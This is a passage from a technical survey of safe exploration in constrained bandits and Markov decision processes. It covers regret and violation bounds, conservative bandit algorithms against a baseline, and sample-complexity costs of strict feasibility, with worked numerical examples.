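All of these guarantees assume that the costs are random with fixed averages. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) gives an example in which an adversary sets the costs instead. The learner chooses between two actions, here called bold and cautious, while the adversary makes the costs in each round low or high. The average cost must not exceed 0.

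| Action | Cheap round | Costly round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | reward 1, cost −1 | reward 1, cost 1 |
| Cautious | reward 0, cost −1 | reward −1, cost −1 |

The adversary plays high-cost rounds until the learner's share of bold actions has fallen to 3/4, then plays the same number of low-cost rounds and repeats the cycle. If the share never falls to 3/4, the average cost stays above 1/2 and the violation grows in proportion to T.

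Suppose the share reaches 3/4 after 1,000 costly rounds. The learner has then earned 750 − 250 = 500. Even if it plays the bold action in all of the next 1,000 rounds, it earns only 1,500 in total. Playing the bold action throughout would have earned 2,000, at a total cost of 0. The learner was cautious for 250 rounds because it couldn't know that cheap rounds would follow.

At the end of each cycle, the learner has played the bold action in at most 7/8 of all rounds, so its regret is at least T/8. This would hold even if the cautious action always had reward 0. Adversarial costs are therefore enough for the impossibility result, even when the losses are fixed. Safe rounds can offset unsafe ones in this game, so a stricter measure of violation would only make the learner's task harder.

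Roy and Das (2026), in *Optimal Regret and Hard Violation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, nevertheless prove regret and violation of order √T when both losses and costs are adversarial. They don't assume that a policy with slack is known, or even that one exists. They translate the CMDP into constrained online convex optimisation, where a learner picks a point each round before seeing that round's loss and constraint. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) gives similar rates in that setting.

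The two kinds of result compare the learner with different policies. As *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) explains, the impossibility holds against the best fixed action that satisfies the constraint over the run as a whole. The newer algorithms compete only with actions that satisfy it in every round. In the game above, such a comparator could play the bold action at most half of the time and would earn 500 over the 2,000 rounds, far less than the learner with 1,500.

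Against this weaker comparator, violation can sometimes grow more slowly than √T. Researchers widely believed that regret of order √T forces violation of order √T in two or more dimensions. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, refuted this by achieving violation of order T^(1/3) in two dimensions. After a million rounds, T^(1/3) is 100 and √T is 1,000. Their learner sees each round's whole constraint function after acting, so the result doesn't carry over to a learner that gets only noisy observations of the actions it takes.

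Another way around the impossibility is to aim for only part of the optimal reward. According to *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), the best algorithms for adversarial losses and constraints compete with a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of it, which is only 9% for ρ = 0.1. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, obtain the same fraction of the *unconstrained* optimum, under a stricter definition of ρ. If the costs are random, their algorithm's regret against the full constrained optimum and its violation are both of order √T.

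The table leaves out logarithms and the size of the CMDP, and takes ρ and s to be below 1.

| Algorithm | What must exist or be known | Regret | Violation | Does a lower bound match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-OPS | Known baseline with slack d | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 0 | Yes |
| CV-OPS | Unknown policy with slack | √T/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ | 1/ρ⁴ | In T; also in ρ if the newer S-OPS analysis applies |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | Unknown policy with known slack s | √T/s | 1/s², with offsetting | Yes for the regret, if s is close to ρ |
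| FlexDOME | Unknown policy with known slack | T^(5/6) | Constant | No; the lower bound is √T/ρ |
| OptCMDP, SV-OPS | Any feasible policy | √T | √T | Yes; regret free of ρ requires this violation |
| Roy and Das (adversarial costs) | Policy feasible in every round | √T | √T | For the regret only |
| Any algorithm (adversarial costs) | Comparator feasible only over the whole run | Order T, unless violation is | Order T, unless regret is | Impossible to avoid both |

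## What does it cost to stay close to a baseline's total reward?

Some learners only have to avoid earning much less than an existing policy would have earned, with no separate cost to limit. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% behind its current revenue at any time.

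In their model, the learner has a baseline arm with known average reward μ₀ and K other arms with unknown average rewards between 0 and 1. After every round t, the average rewards of the arms it has pulled so far must add up to at least

(1 − α)μ₀t,

except with a small probability δ. This amount is the floor, and α is the fraction the learner may give up. In the clinic, where the standard dose relieves 40% of patients, α = 0.1 would give a floor of 0.36 recoveries per patient.

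### Exploring on savings

The learner's savings are its total reward minus the floor. Each baseline round adds αμ₀. A round on another arm adds that arm's average reward minus (1 − α)μ₀, which may be negative.

With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, each baseline round adds 0.05 to the learner's margin over the required total reward. A new arm might have a reward of 0 and use up 0.45 of that margin, so the learner has to play the baseline nine times before its first trial. With α = 0.01, it has to play the baseline 99 times.

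The obvious strategy, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to play the baseline at the start until the learner has enough slack to cover the worst-case regret of the whole run. That regret is of order √(KT), so the learner needs about √(KT)/(αμ₀) baseline rounds. The constraint then multiplies regret by up to 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 for α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5.

Their better algorithm, Conservative UCB, alternates between saving and exploring. It builds on UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit algorithm that always plays the arm with the highest plausible reward. In each round, it

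1. computes a confidence interval for the average reward of every arm;
2. picks the arm whose interval has the highest upper end;
3. works out the savings it would be sure to have after pulling that arm, counting every past and present pull of a non-baseline arm at the lower end of its current interval;
4. pulls the arm if these savings are not negative, and otherwise plays the baseline.

Step 3 uses the latest estimates to value old pulls. If an arm turns out to be good, its early pulls count for more than they did at first, and the learner can use the difference to explore.

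The extra regret is at most of order K/(αμ₀), up to a logarithmic factor, because each arm can use up only a limited amount of savings. UCB soon stops pulling a poor arm, and an arm that beats the floor adds to the savings once its confidence interval is narrow enough. If the learner has to estimate μ₀, only the constants change.

The constants in Wu and colleagues' regret bound are large. In one of their test problems, the baseline has reward 0.5, one arm has 0.6 and three have 0.4. For α = 0.1 and a million rounds, the bound is about 41,000, compared with a regret of 100,000 for never leaving the baseline. For 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 27,500, while never leaving the baseline gives a regret of only 1,000. In their simulations, Conservative UCB did nearly as well as unconstrained UCB in long runs.

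### Improvements too small to look for

A loss of order K/(αμ₀) is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose one of the K arms may be better than the baseline by Δ, while the rest are worse by Δ. To find out whether a better arm exists, the learner must pull each arm about 1/Δ² times, which loses about K/Δ in total if none does. The floor allows a total loss of only αμ₀T, so the learner can't safely test for an improvement smaller than about K/(αμ₀T). Missing an improvement of this size over T rounds loses about K/(αμ₀), regardless of T.

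In the precise version, Wu and colleagues consider any algorithm whose expected total reward is at least (1 − α)μ₀T on every problem. For each such algorithm, there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least the larger of

K/((16e + 8)αμ₀) and √(KT)/√(16e + 8),

where 16e + 8 is about 51.5. The theorem requires both μ₀ and 1 − μ₀ to be at least √(K/T) times the larger of 1/(2√α) and √(e + 1/2).

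The following proof of the first part uses K = 10, μ₀ = 0.5, α = 0.01 and T = 5,000, with normally distributed reward noise of variance 1. The claimed bound is 38.8, so suppose some algorithm has expected regret of at most 38.8 on every problem.

1. In problem 0, all ten arms have reward 0.4. The floor allows an expected loss of at most 0.01 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 25, which is 250 pulls of these arms. By Markov's inequality, the learner pulls any particular arm at most 500 times with probability at least 1/2.
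2. In problem i, arm i has reward 0.6 instead. Every round on another arm loses at least 0.1, so the learner spends at most 388 rounds elsewhere on average. If it pulled arm i at most 500 times, it would spend at least 4,500 rounds elsewhere. The probability of that is at most 388/4,500, or 8.6%.
3. The same event thus has a probability of at least 50% in problem 0 and at most 8.6% in problem i. This requires a total KL divergence of at least 0.53 between the two.
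4. Only pulls of arm i help to tell the problems apart, and each has a divergence of 0.2²/2 = 0.02. The learner must therefore pull arm i more than 26 times on average in problem 0.
5. This holds for each of the ten arms. Together, they take more than 260 pulls and lose more than 26, which is over the limit of 25.

The proof uses the floor only in the last round, so the same lower bound applies to a learner that may fall below the floor in earlier rounds but must meet it by the end.

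The table shows when the ordinary price of learning overtakes the price of safety, for K = 10 and μ₀ = 0.5.

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the safety term, K/(αμ₀) | 200 | 2,000 |
| √(KT) overtakes it at | T = 4,000 | T = 400,000 |
| Safety term with the proven constant | 3.9 | 38.8 |
| √(KT)/7.2 overtakes it at | T = 78 | T = 7,768 |
| The theorem applies from | T = 129 | T = 1,000 |

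With the proven constants, the safety term is never the larger term when α = 0.1. When α = 0.01, it is larger only between 1,000 and about 7,800 rounds.

### Why the cost does not grow with T

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, refine the safety term to

KΔ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)),

where Δ₀ is the gap between the best arm's reward and the baseline's. They prove upper and lower bounds of this order, up to logarithms. If Δ₀ is much larger than αμ₀, the term is close to K/(αμ₀), as in the hard problems of Wu and colleagues. If the baseline is nearly the best arm, playing it loses little. With K = 10, αμ₀ = 0.05 and Δ₀ = 0.001, the term is 3.9 instead of 200.

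This is the start-up term 1/(dρ) from the per-round constraints, multiplied by KΔ₀. The baseline's slack d is αμ₀, and the largest slack of any arm, ρ, is αμ₀ + Δ₀. The other term, √T/ρ, does not appear here. It came from having to mix in a safer policy with lower reward, but when the constraint is a floor on reward, the safest arm also has the highest reward.

The difference doesn't come from savings, which carry over between rounds here but not under a per-round constraint. A learner with a separate cost still has regret of order √T/ρ when low-cost rounds can offset high-cost ones and only the net violation must stay bounded. A floor on reward adds only a one-off amount to regret, up to logarithmic factors, even if the learner can't save.

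| | Constraint on every round | Constraint on the running total |
|---|---|---|
| The best policy has slack | One-off cost | One-off cost |
| The best policy is exactly at the limit | Order √T/ρ | Order √T/ρ |

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) studies the top left case. Each action the learner takes must have an expected reward of at least 1 − α times the baseline's. Actions are points in a convex region, and the reward is an unknown linear function of the point, so the learner can explore by moving slightly away from the baseline. In one of the paper's simulations, the baseline has reward 0.5 and α is 0.2. If the learner knows that the function's coefficient vector has length at most 1, it can safely put 6.7% of the weight on a random direction and the rest on the baseline.

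Once these cautious rounds have provided enough data about every direction, the learner can verify that the best action is safe, and from then on it runs like an ordinary linear bandit algorithm. Moradipari and colleagues prove that the number of cautious rounds grows only as log T, whereas the best earlier bound was of order √T.

The dependence on α is much worse than with savings, at up to 1/α⁴, which is 100 million for α = 0.01. One factor of 1/α² arises because the random step must be proportional to α, so the information it yields is proportional to α². The other arises because the learner may need to estimate rewards to within about αμ₀.

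Moradipari and colleagues also consider a constraint on a second unknown quantity instead of the reward. The added regret is still one-off, but they assume that the best action satisfies the constraint at least as well as the baseline does, so the constraint again has slack at the best action. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) extends the per-round floor on reward to networks of learners, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) extends it to several related tasks.

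Savings matter most when arms are unrelated and the learner can't mix them. If every pull had to meet the reward floor by itself, a learner with ten unknown arms could never try any of them, but with savings it can try one after nine baseline rounds.

### Many states and steps

Yang and colleagues' argument works for any problem with a known unconstrained regret rate, including CMDPs whose constraint is a minimum total reward. Let the unconstrained regret after t episodes of exploration be ξ√t, and let V₀ be the baseline's expected reward per episode.

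1. The best policy beats the floor by αV₀ + Δ₀ per episode. After t exploratory episodes, the learner is therefore behind the floor by ξ√t − (αV₀ + Δ₀)t, if it has no savings.
2. This shortfall first rises and then falls. Its maximum is ξ²/(4(αV₀ + Δ₀)), whatever T is.
3. Each baseline episode covers αV₀ of the shortfall and loses Δ₀ in reward. The regret from baseline episodes is then of order ξ²Δ₀/(αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀)).

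For a bandit with K = 10, αμ₀ = 0.05 and Δ₀ = 0.1, take ξ = √10 and ignore logarithms. The shortfall peaks at 16.7 after 111 exploratory rounds. Covering it takes 333 baseline rounds, which add 33 to the regret. BudgetFirst, which first builds up enough reward margin to cover the regret of the whole run, would play the baseline about 63,000 times in a million rounds and add 6,300 to the regret.

The same curve gives both the lower and upper bounds. Any learner must build up enough slack to cover the shortfall implied by the unconstrained lower bound, and a learner that does this in advance can then run an ordinary algorithm. If it doesn't know Δ₀, it can use lower confidence bounds to check its slack, as Conservative UCB does, with the same order of regret.

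The printed proof of the lower bound doesn't cover large margins. It applies the unconstrained bound at the number of episodes where the shortfall peaks, and for bandits that number is large enough for the unconstrained bound to hold only if αμ₀ + Δ₀ is at most 1/54. The proof by Wu and colleagues doesn't have this restriction.

In each setting, the regret is of order ξ√T + ξ²Δ₀/(αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀)), with these values of ξ²:

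| Setting | ξ² in the lower bound | ξ² in the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with K arms | K | K |
| Linear bandit in n dimensions | n² | n² |
| S states, A actions, H steps | H³SA | H³SA |
| Rewards and transitions linear in n features | n²H³ | n³H⁴ |

The mismatch in the last row comes from the unconstrained algorithm that Yang and colleagues build on. Their bound for finitely many states improves on the one in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), whose one-off term is larger by a factor of H²S.

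In an example with ten states, three actions and ten steps per episode, the baseline earns 5 per episode, the best policy earns 6, and α is 0.1. The one-off term is then 30,000 × 1/(0.5 × 1.5) = 40,000, and √(H³SAT) exceeds it after about 53,000 episodes.

A constraint on total reward lets a robot fall over in one episode if it did well in earlier ones. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires the expected reward of every episode to stay above a fixed floor, which the baseline exceeds by κ. Its algorithm, StepMix, mixes policies instead of relying on surplus reward from earlier episodes. It considers policies that follow the baseline for the first h steps and then switch to the policy that looks best. Among those certain to stay above the floor, it finds the one that switches earliest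 and mixes it with the policy that switches one step earlier.

StepMix keeps the unconstrained rate of √(H³SAT) and adds a one-off term of order

H³SAΔ₀(1/κ² + S/κ) + H³S²A.

Li and colleagues say this matches the lower bound for a running total up to a constant. But 1/κ² is 1 + Δ₀/κ times as large as 1/(κ(κ + Δ₀)), which is 3 times in the example above, where κ is 0.5, and would be 101 times if κ were 0.01.

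They also compared StepMix with DOPE and OptPess-LP, two algorithms for general cost limits, by rewriting the reward floor as a limit on cost. On a small problem with four states, two actions and three steps, DOPE stopped following the baseline sooner than StepMix but had much higher regret, while OptPess-LP never stopped following it.

StepMix can work without being given a baseline policy if it has enough recorded episodes from a safe one. It needs about H⁵SA/κ² episodes, where κ is now half of the recorded policy's slack. In the example, that is 48 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

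### A floor that must hold with certainty

So far, the floor has applied to expected rewards, but a company in debt may care about the money it actually receives. Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, require the total reward received to stay above the floor in every round with probability 1.

Their algorithm, GenCB, checks safety without confidence intervals. It tries a new arm only if the rewards received so far would keep the total at or above the floor even if that pull returned 0. With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the first trial again comes after nine baseline rounds. A reward of 0 leaves no surplus above the floor, while a reward of 1 leaves a surplus of 1.0, which is enough for two more trials even if the arm is bad and the first result was luck.

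Certainty is possible only because rewards can't be negative and the baseline always gives the same known reward. The clinic could not guarantee this, because the first patient on the standard dose may not recover, which would leave the total at 0, below the floor of 0.36.

GenCB's extra regret doesn't grow with T, because bad luck adds only about √t to the shortfall after t trials, while the best arm's lead over the floor grows in proportion to t. Conservative UCB's extra regret contains a factor of log T if its failure probability is set to 1/T, as is usual.

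However, the bound Du and colleagues prove can be about 1/(αμ₀ + Δ₀) times as large as the one for Conservative UCB, for example when most arms are 2Δ₀ below the best. With αμ₀ = 0.005 and Δ₀ = 0.1, the factor is about 9.5. In their simulations, GenCB still had lower regret than Conservative UCB, because it checks actual rewards instead of cautious estimates and so plays the baseline less often.

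### When savings are harder to measure or to build

If an adversary chooses the rewards of the other arms, the extra regret in Wu and colleagues' bound rises to order K/(αμ₀)², up to logarithms. For K = 10 and μ₀ = 0.5, this expression equals 4,000 when α = 0.1 and 400,000 when α = 0.01. Wu and colleagues left open whether the square is necessary.

The task is easier when the baseline sometimes plays every arm, because the learner gathers information while following it. According to *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), a 2025 algorithm uses such a baseline to achieve constant expected loss relative to the baseline and regret near √T against an adversary.

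*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies a learner that shows a user two items and observes only which one the user prefers. These comparisons reveal differences in quality but not the overall level, so a cautious estimate of total reward may never become precise. The paper shows that an existing savings test for linear bandits can then cause linear regret.

They instead score an item by its probability of beating the best one available. The learner knows without any data that the best item scores exactly 1/2. A pair gets the score of its better item, so any pair that includes the baseline is safe, and the learner can choose the other item for the information it provides. Apart from logarithmic factors, the extra regret doesn't grow with T. It is of order n²/α² in n dimensions, ignoring factors that depend on the baseline and on how sharply preferences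 respond to quality.

In *SHPRR* (2026), the learner searches for the best arm and can't play the baseline. It starts with a fixed allowance for how far the total reward it receives may fall behind the baseline's average total, and only pulls with rewards above the baseline's average replenish that allowance. If every arm is worse than the baseline by 0.1 on average, an allowance of 20 lasts for about 200 pulls.

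## How many samples does it take to return a policy that is certain to be safe?

A learner that practises in a simulator harms nobody, however badly it acts there. Only the policy it finally returns has to keep the constraint. Safety might seem free in that case, since the learner can try every action as often as it likes and needs no baseline. Yet it takes more samples to return a policy that satisfies the constraint exactly than one that may exceed it slightly, and the difference can be enormous. ("Certain" means with probability at least 1 − δ, and the constraint still concerns the policy's expected total cost.)

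Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out the difference for discounted problems. To return a policy within ε of the best feasible one, a learner needs, up to logarithms,

- SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples under relaxed feasibility, where the policy may exceed the threshold by up to ε;
- SA/((1 − γ)⁵ρ²ε²) samples under strict feasibility, where it may not exceed the threshold at all.

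The first rate is the same as for a problem with no constraint.

### Where the extra factor comes from

Any method for relaxed feasibility also solves the strict problem if the learner first tightens the threshold.

1. Lower the threshold by Δ, and run the relaxed method with a permitted error of Δ instead of ε. The returned policy exceeds the lowered threshold by at most Δ, so it satisfies the real one.
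2. The lower threshold costs some reward. As with a safety buffer during learning, mixing in the policy with the largest slack meets it. Total discounted rewards lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so this loses at most Δ/(ρ(1 − γ)).
3. The relaxed method may lose another Δ. Since ρ is at most 1/(1 − γ), the two losses together are at most 2Δ/(ρ(1 − γ)). This equals ε if Δ = ερ(1 − γ)/2.
4. With this Δ in place of ε, the relaxed formula becomes 4SA/((1 − γ)⁵ρ²ε²).

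The strict rate is the relaxed rate divided by ((1 − γ)ρ)², where (1 − γ)ρ is the Slater margin as a share of the largest possible total cost. The table gives the numbers for ten states, three actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| ρ | Share of the largest possible cost | Order of Δ | Relaxed | Strict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0.1 | 3 million | 3 million | 1 |
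| 1 | 10% | 0.01 | 3 million | 300 million | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.001 | 3 million | 30 billion | 10,000 |

With ρ = 10 no policy can break the constraint, so it is no surprise that safety is free there.

In their proof, Vaswani and colleagues require cost estimates accurate to ερ(1 − γ)/50 for strict feasibility but only to ε/8 for relaxed feasibility. The difference between the constants 50 and 8 increases every ratio in the table by a factor of about 39.

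### Why relaxed feasibility does not depend on ρ

Under relaxed feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues instead loosen the threshold by 3ε/8, so the truly best policy still looks feasible despite estimation errors and the learner gives up no reward for safety.

The algorithm samples every state and action equally often and estimates the transition probabilities. It then solves an ordinary MDP many times, each time with a penalty per unit of cost that it adjusts as OptPess-PrimalDual does, and returns a random mixture of all the solutions.

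The Lagrange multiplier never needs to be much larger than the range of total rewards divided by the available slack. In the strict problem, this ratio is of order 1/(ρ(1 − γ)), the same exchange rate between cost and reward as in step 2. In the relaxed problem, loosening the threshold gives every feasible policy slack of order ε, so the multiplier stays bounded even if ρ is tiny.

Solving the estimated CMDP with an arbitrary planner would be simpler, but for that approach Vaswani and colleagues prove only a sample bound that scales with S²A instead of SA, which is ten times as many samples when there are ten states. When the Lagrange multipliers come from a finite grid, each step solves an ordinary MDP, so the sharper bounds for ordinary MDPs apply.

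The strict version uses ρ to set the threshold, but a learner that doesn't know ρ can estimate it to within 20% from about SA/((1 − γ)³ρ²) samples. In the example with ρ = 1, this adds 30,000 samples to the 300 million.

### A difference too small to matter for reward

Vaswani and colleagues show that no method can avoid the factor 1/ρ², and they explain why with two arms. One arm has reward 10 but exceeds the threshold by ρ. The other has reward 0 and slack ρ. The best policy plays each half of the time and earns 5. A learner that underestimates the second arm's slack by ε′ plays that arm more often than necessary and loses about 10ε′/(4ρ). With ρ = 0.1, an error of 0.004 in the cost loses 0.1 in reward.

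The hard problems for the theorem hide such an error among many states and actions. Vaswani and colleagues reverse the sign of the cost limit, so the constraint becomes a minimum for a second reward, here called the score. The learner first walks down a tree to one of many branches, where it chooses between resting and working. Resting earns no reward but scores ρ above the minimum. Working earns a reward of 1 per step but scores slightly below the minimum. Each action at work has some probability of keeping the learner there, and otherwise the work ends for good.

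In the null problem, all actions have the same probability of staying at work, except for a single, slightly better action in one reference branch. Each alternative problem makes one of the other actions even better than that one. For example, with γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.1 and a minimum score of 4, resting scores 4.1, ignoring the discount for the walk.

| Action at work | Chance of staying | Total reward | Total score | Largest safe share of work | Reward of that policy |
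|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.89% | 5.00 | 3.900 | 50.0% | 2.50 |
| Reference | 88.93% | 5.01 | 3.908 | 52.0% | 2.61 |
| Special | 88.98% | 5.02 | 3.916 | 54.2% | 2.72 |

The special action adds only 0.02 to the reward from working. Without the constraint, a learner with ε = 0.1 could ignore this action. But the action also raises the score, so the learner can work more often, and the reward of the whole policy rises by 0.22.

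Suppose the learner must succeed with probability 99% on every one of these problems.

1. In the null problem, it returns a policy that is safe there with probability at least 99%.
2. Any policy that is safe in the null problem earns at most 2.61 in an alternative problem, which is more than 0.1 below the best. There, the learner may return such a policy with probability at most 1%.
3. The probability of this event therefore differs by at least 0.98 between the two problems. By Pinsker's inequality, the total divergence must be at least 2 × 0.98², or 1.92.
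4. Only samples of the special action help to tell the problems apart, and each has a divergence of about 0.000004. In the null problem, the learner needs some 480,000 samples of that action on average.
5. Any of the ordinary actions could be the special one. With ten branches of three actions each, the total is about 14.5 million.

The proof by Vaswani and colleagues uses the same logic but tracks the weight that the returned policy gives to the reference branch. In general, the special action's advantage has to be of order ερ(1 − γ), so the required number of samples is of order SA log(1/δ)/((1 − γ)⁵ρ²ε²). The theorem covers discount factors close to 1 and small ε and δ.

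Under relaxed feasibility, this example needs no samples. A policy that always works with an ordinary action misses the minimum score by 0.1, which is just allowed, and earns 5.

### Long-run averages

A discount factor makes little sense for a system that runs indefinitely, such as a sensor network with a limit on its average power. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, measure reward and cost per step in the long run. Two quantities replace 1/(1 − γ):

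- B is an upper limit on the expected time until a policy reaches the states it will keep returning to, for any starting state and any deterministic policy.
- h limits how much the starting state can matter in total, once the long-run average has been subtracted at every step. If one start is worth 5 more units of reward than another with the same long-run average, h is at least 5.

Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs SA(B + h)/ε² samples under relaxed feasibility and SA(B + h)/(ρ²ε²) under strict feasibility. Strict feasibility now takes 1/ρ² times as many samples, because average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and tightening the threshold by Δ lowers the average reward by at most Δ/ρ.

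With 30 state-action pairs, B + h = 10, ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the two counts are 3 million and 300 million. They match the counts in the discounted example for ρ = 1, where ε and ρ were totals over roughly ten steps instead of averages.

The upper bounds depend on an extra condition that limits how much the randomness of the transitions can build up in a policy's value. Wei and colleagues prove the part of the lower bound with h for all learners, but the part with B only for learners that sample every state and action equally often. So a learner that adapts its sampling might still need fewer samples on problems where policies take a long time to settle.

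### Learning from episodes

Without a simulator, a learner has to reach a state before it can observe anything there. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) prove that this doesn't change the rates. For episodes of H steps, their algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes under relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ρ²ε²) under strict feasibility. The lower bound for learners with a simulator also applies here, because such a learner could generate the episodes itself. However, they convert that bound from discounted problems to episodes only in a brief remark.

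The algorithm returns a safe policy but does not keep training safe. It uses low estimates of the costs to encourage exploration, and compensates by lowering the threshold by ρε/(2H). It then returns a random choice among all the policies it has played. This mixture is safe as long as the average cost over all episodes is within the threshold, so episodes below the threshold can offset episodes above it.

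With ten states, three actions, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the tightening is 0.005 per episode, and the estimation errors add up to about √(30,000K) over K episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on net violation rises to 1.5 million over the first 300 million episodes and returns to zero after 1.2 billion. Even then, a single policy drawn from the mixture may be unsafe.

Safe training need not take much longer. MA-OPS plays only safe policies, so their average is also safe. The regret bound of MA-OPS implies that this average has an error below ε after about 1/(ρ²ε²) + 1/(dρε) episodes, ignoring the size of the CMDP. The second term is larger only if d is below ρε.

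### A limit on the probability of a high cost

A policy with an acceptable expected cost may still have a small chance of a disastrous one. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, therefore limit the probability that the total discounted cost goes over a budget. Their learner must return a policy that satisfies this limit exactly. They compare its reward with that of the best policy whose probability of going over budget is below the limit by at least ν (calculated with slightly cautious rounding). The required number of samples is of order

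SA × (1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ν²)),

and they prove a matching lower bound.

Here the samples needed for reward and for safety add up, whereas in the strict bound of Vaswani and colleagues ε and ρ multiply. This is because the comparison policy itself has a slack of ν, so a learner can tighten its limit by a little less than ν without losing reward relative to that policy. A policy right at the limit could earn much more, and the theorem doesn't measure that loss. With 30 state-action pairs, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, both terms are 3 million for ν = 0.01. For ν = 0.001, the safety term is 300 million.

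The safety term remains even when every reward is zero, as in one family of hard problems where the learner starts in a random decision state. One action in that state is safer than the others, and the constraint limits the probability of leaving the state too early. The following example uses γ = 0.9 and ν = 0.001.

- The safer action keeps the learner in its state with probability 97.5% per step, and every other action with probability 96.22%.
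- The probability of leaving within ten steps is 22.4% with the safer action and 32.0% with any other. The limit is 22.5%.
- A policy may therefore use the wrong action throughout in only about 1% of the decision states.

Each observation has a divergence of about 0.003, so the learner needs hundreds of observations of each action before it can return any safe policy. Halving ν halves the difference between the actions and quadruples the number of observations needed.

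The upper bound assumes that each action can lead to only a few states, and that the learner has a planner for the estimated problem. The second assumption is strong, because finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even when the transition probabilities are known. The knapsack problem is a special case of it.

Lu and Yi also simulated a battery in a small power network, with a limit of 15% on the probability of too much overload. With 5,000 samples per state and action, their method found the best safe policy in all 60 trials. An alternative method, which enforced the same limit indirectly through a strict limit on expected cost, returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples. With a million samples it returned one, but its reward was slightly lower, at 4.455 compared with 4.464.

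### Experience with similar tasks

Training on related tasks can replace some of the samples. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, consider a learner that first trains in simulators, where it may break constraints, on tasks from some distribution. It then faces a new task from the same distribution in the real world, where every policy it tries must be safe. They assume that a single policy has a slack of at least ξ on all the tasks.

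The learner keeps one such policy from training, plus a list of candidate policies with predicted rewards and costs. Each candidate is nearly optimal for one kind of task. On the new task, the learner picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward and mixes it into the safe policy with a probability that starts at zero and increases. If the observed rewards or costs differ from the predictions, it drops the candidate and tries the next one.

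The number of real-world samples is of order

C/((1 − γ)⁵ξ²ε²),

which is the strict rate with C in place of SA. C is the number of tasks needed so that nearly every task in the distribution lies within a distance of ξε(1 − γ)³ from one of them. For γ = 0.9, ξ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this distance is 0.0001. If the tasks differ in a single parameter, normally distributed with standard deviation 0.01, C is roughly 200. That would be a great help with 10,000 state-action pairs but none with 30. If the tasks vary evenly in many dimensions, C soon becomes too large for training to help.

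Ni and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound for some task distributions. It applies even to learners that can sample the new task in a simulator and only have to return a safe policy. So if a learner starts with a safe policy with slack ξ, staying safe throughout the real-world phase doesn't raise the worst-case rate.

### When safe exploration looks free

An earlier paper, *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022), makes a broader claim in its title. Its learner explores without any reward signal, and every exploration episode must be safe. The learner then receives a reward function and possibly a new constraint, and must return a nearly optimal safe policy without exploring further.

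In this setting, the learner knows the cost function, a baseline policy and a slack d that the baseline is guaranteed to have. Only the transition probabilities are unknown. The Slater margin is ρ during exploration and at least ρ′ for any later constraint. Rewards and costs are scaled so that neither can total more than 1 over an episode.

Their method, SWEET, plays the baseline until it can estimate the baseline's cost well enough. It then plays whichever policy has the most uncertain value among those it can certify as safe. This also gives it information about unsafe policies, because a safe mixture can include one. If a mixture plays an unsafe policy with probability 10%, the mixture's value is at least a tenth as uncertain as that policy's. So once SWEET has estimated the value of every such mixture to within 0.002, it has estimated the unsafe policy's value to within 0.02.

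For finitely many states and actions, the number of episodes is of order HS²A times the expression in the table, ignoring logarithmic factors. The last column uses ε = ρ = ρ′ = 0.1 and d = 0.05.

| What must be safe | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/ε² | 100 |
| Exploration | (1/ρ²)(1/ε² + 1/d²) | 50,000 |
| Exploration and the returned policy | (1/ρ²)(1/(ρ′²ε²) + 1/d²) | 1,040,000 |

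"Nearly no additional" is true only if one treats the margins as constants. In this example, safe exploration multiplies the number of episodes by 500, and also requiring the returned policy to be safe raises the multiple to 10,400. The factor 1/ρ′² is consistent with Vaswani and colleagues, who found that strict feasibility multiplies the number of samples by 1/((1 − γ)ρ)², which is the same quantity before the rewards and costs are scaled.

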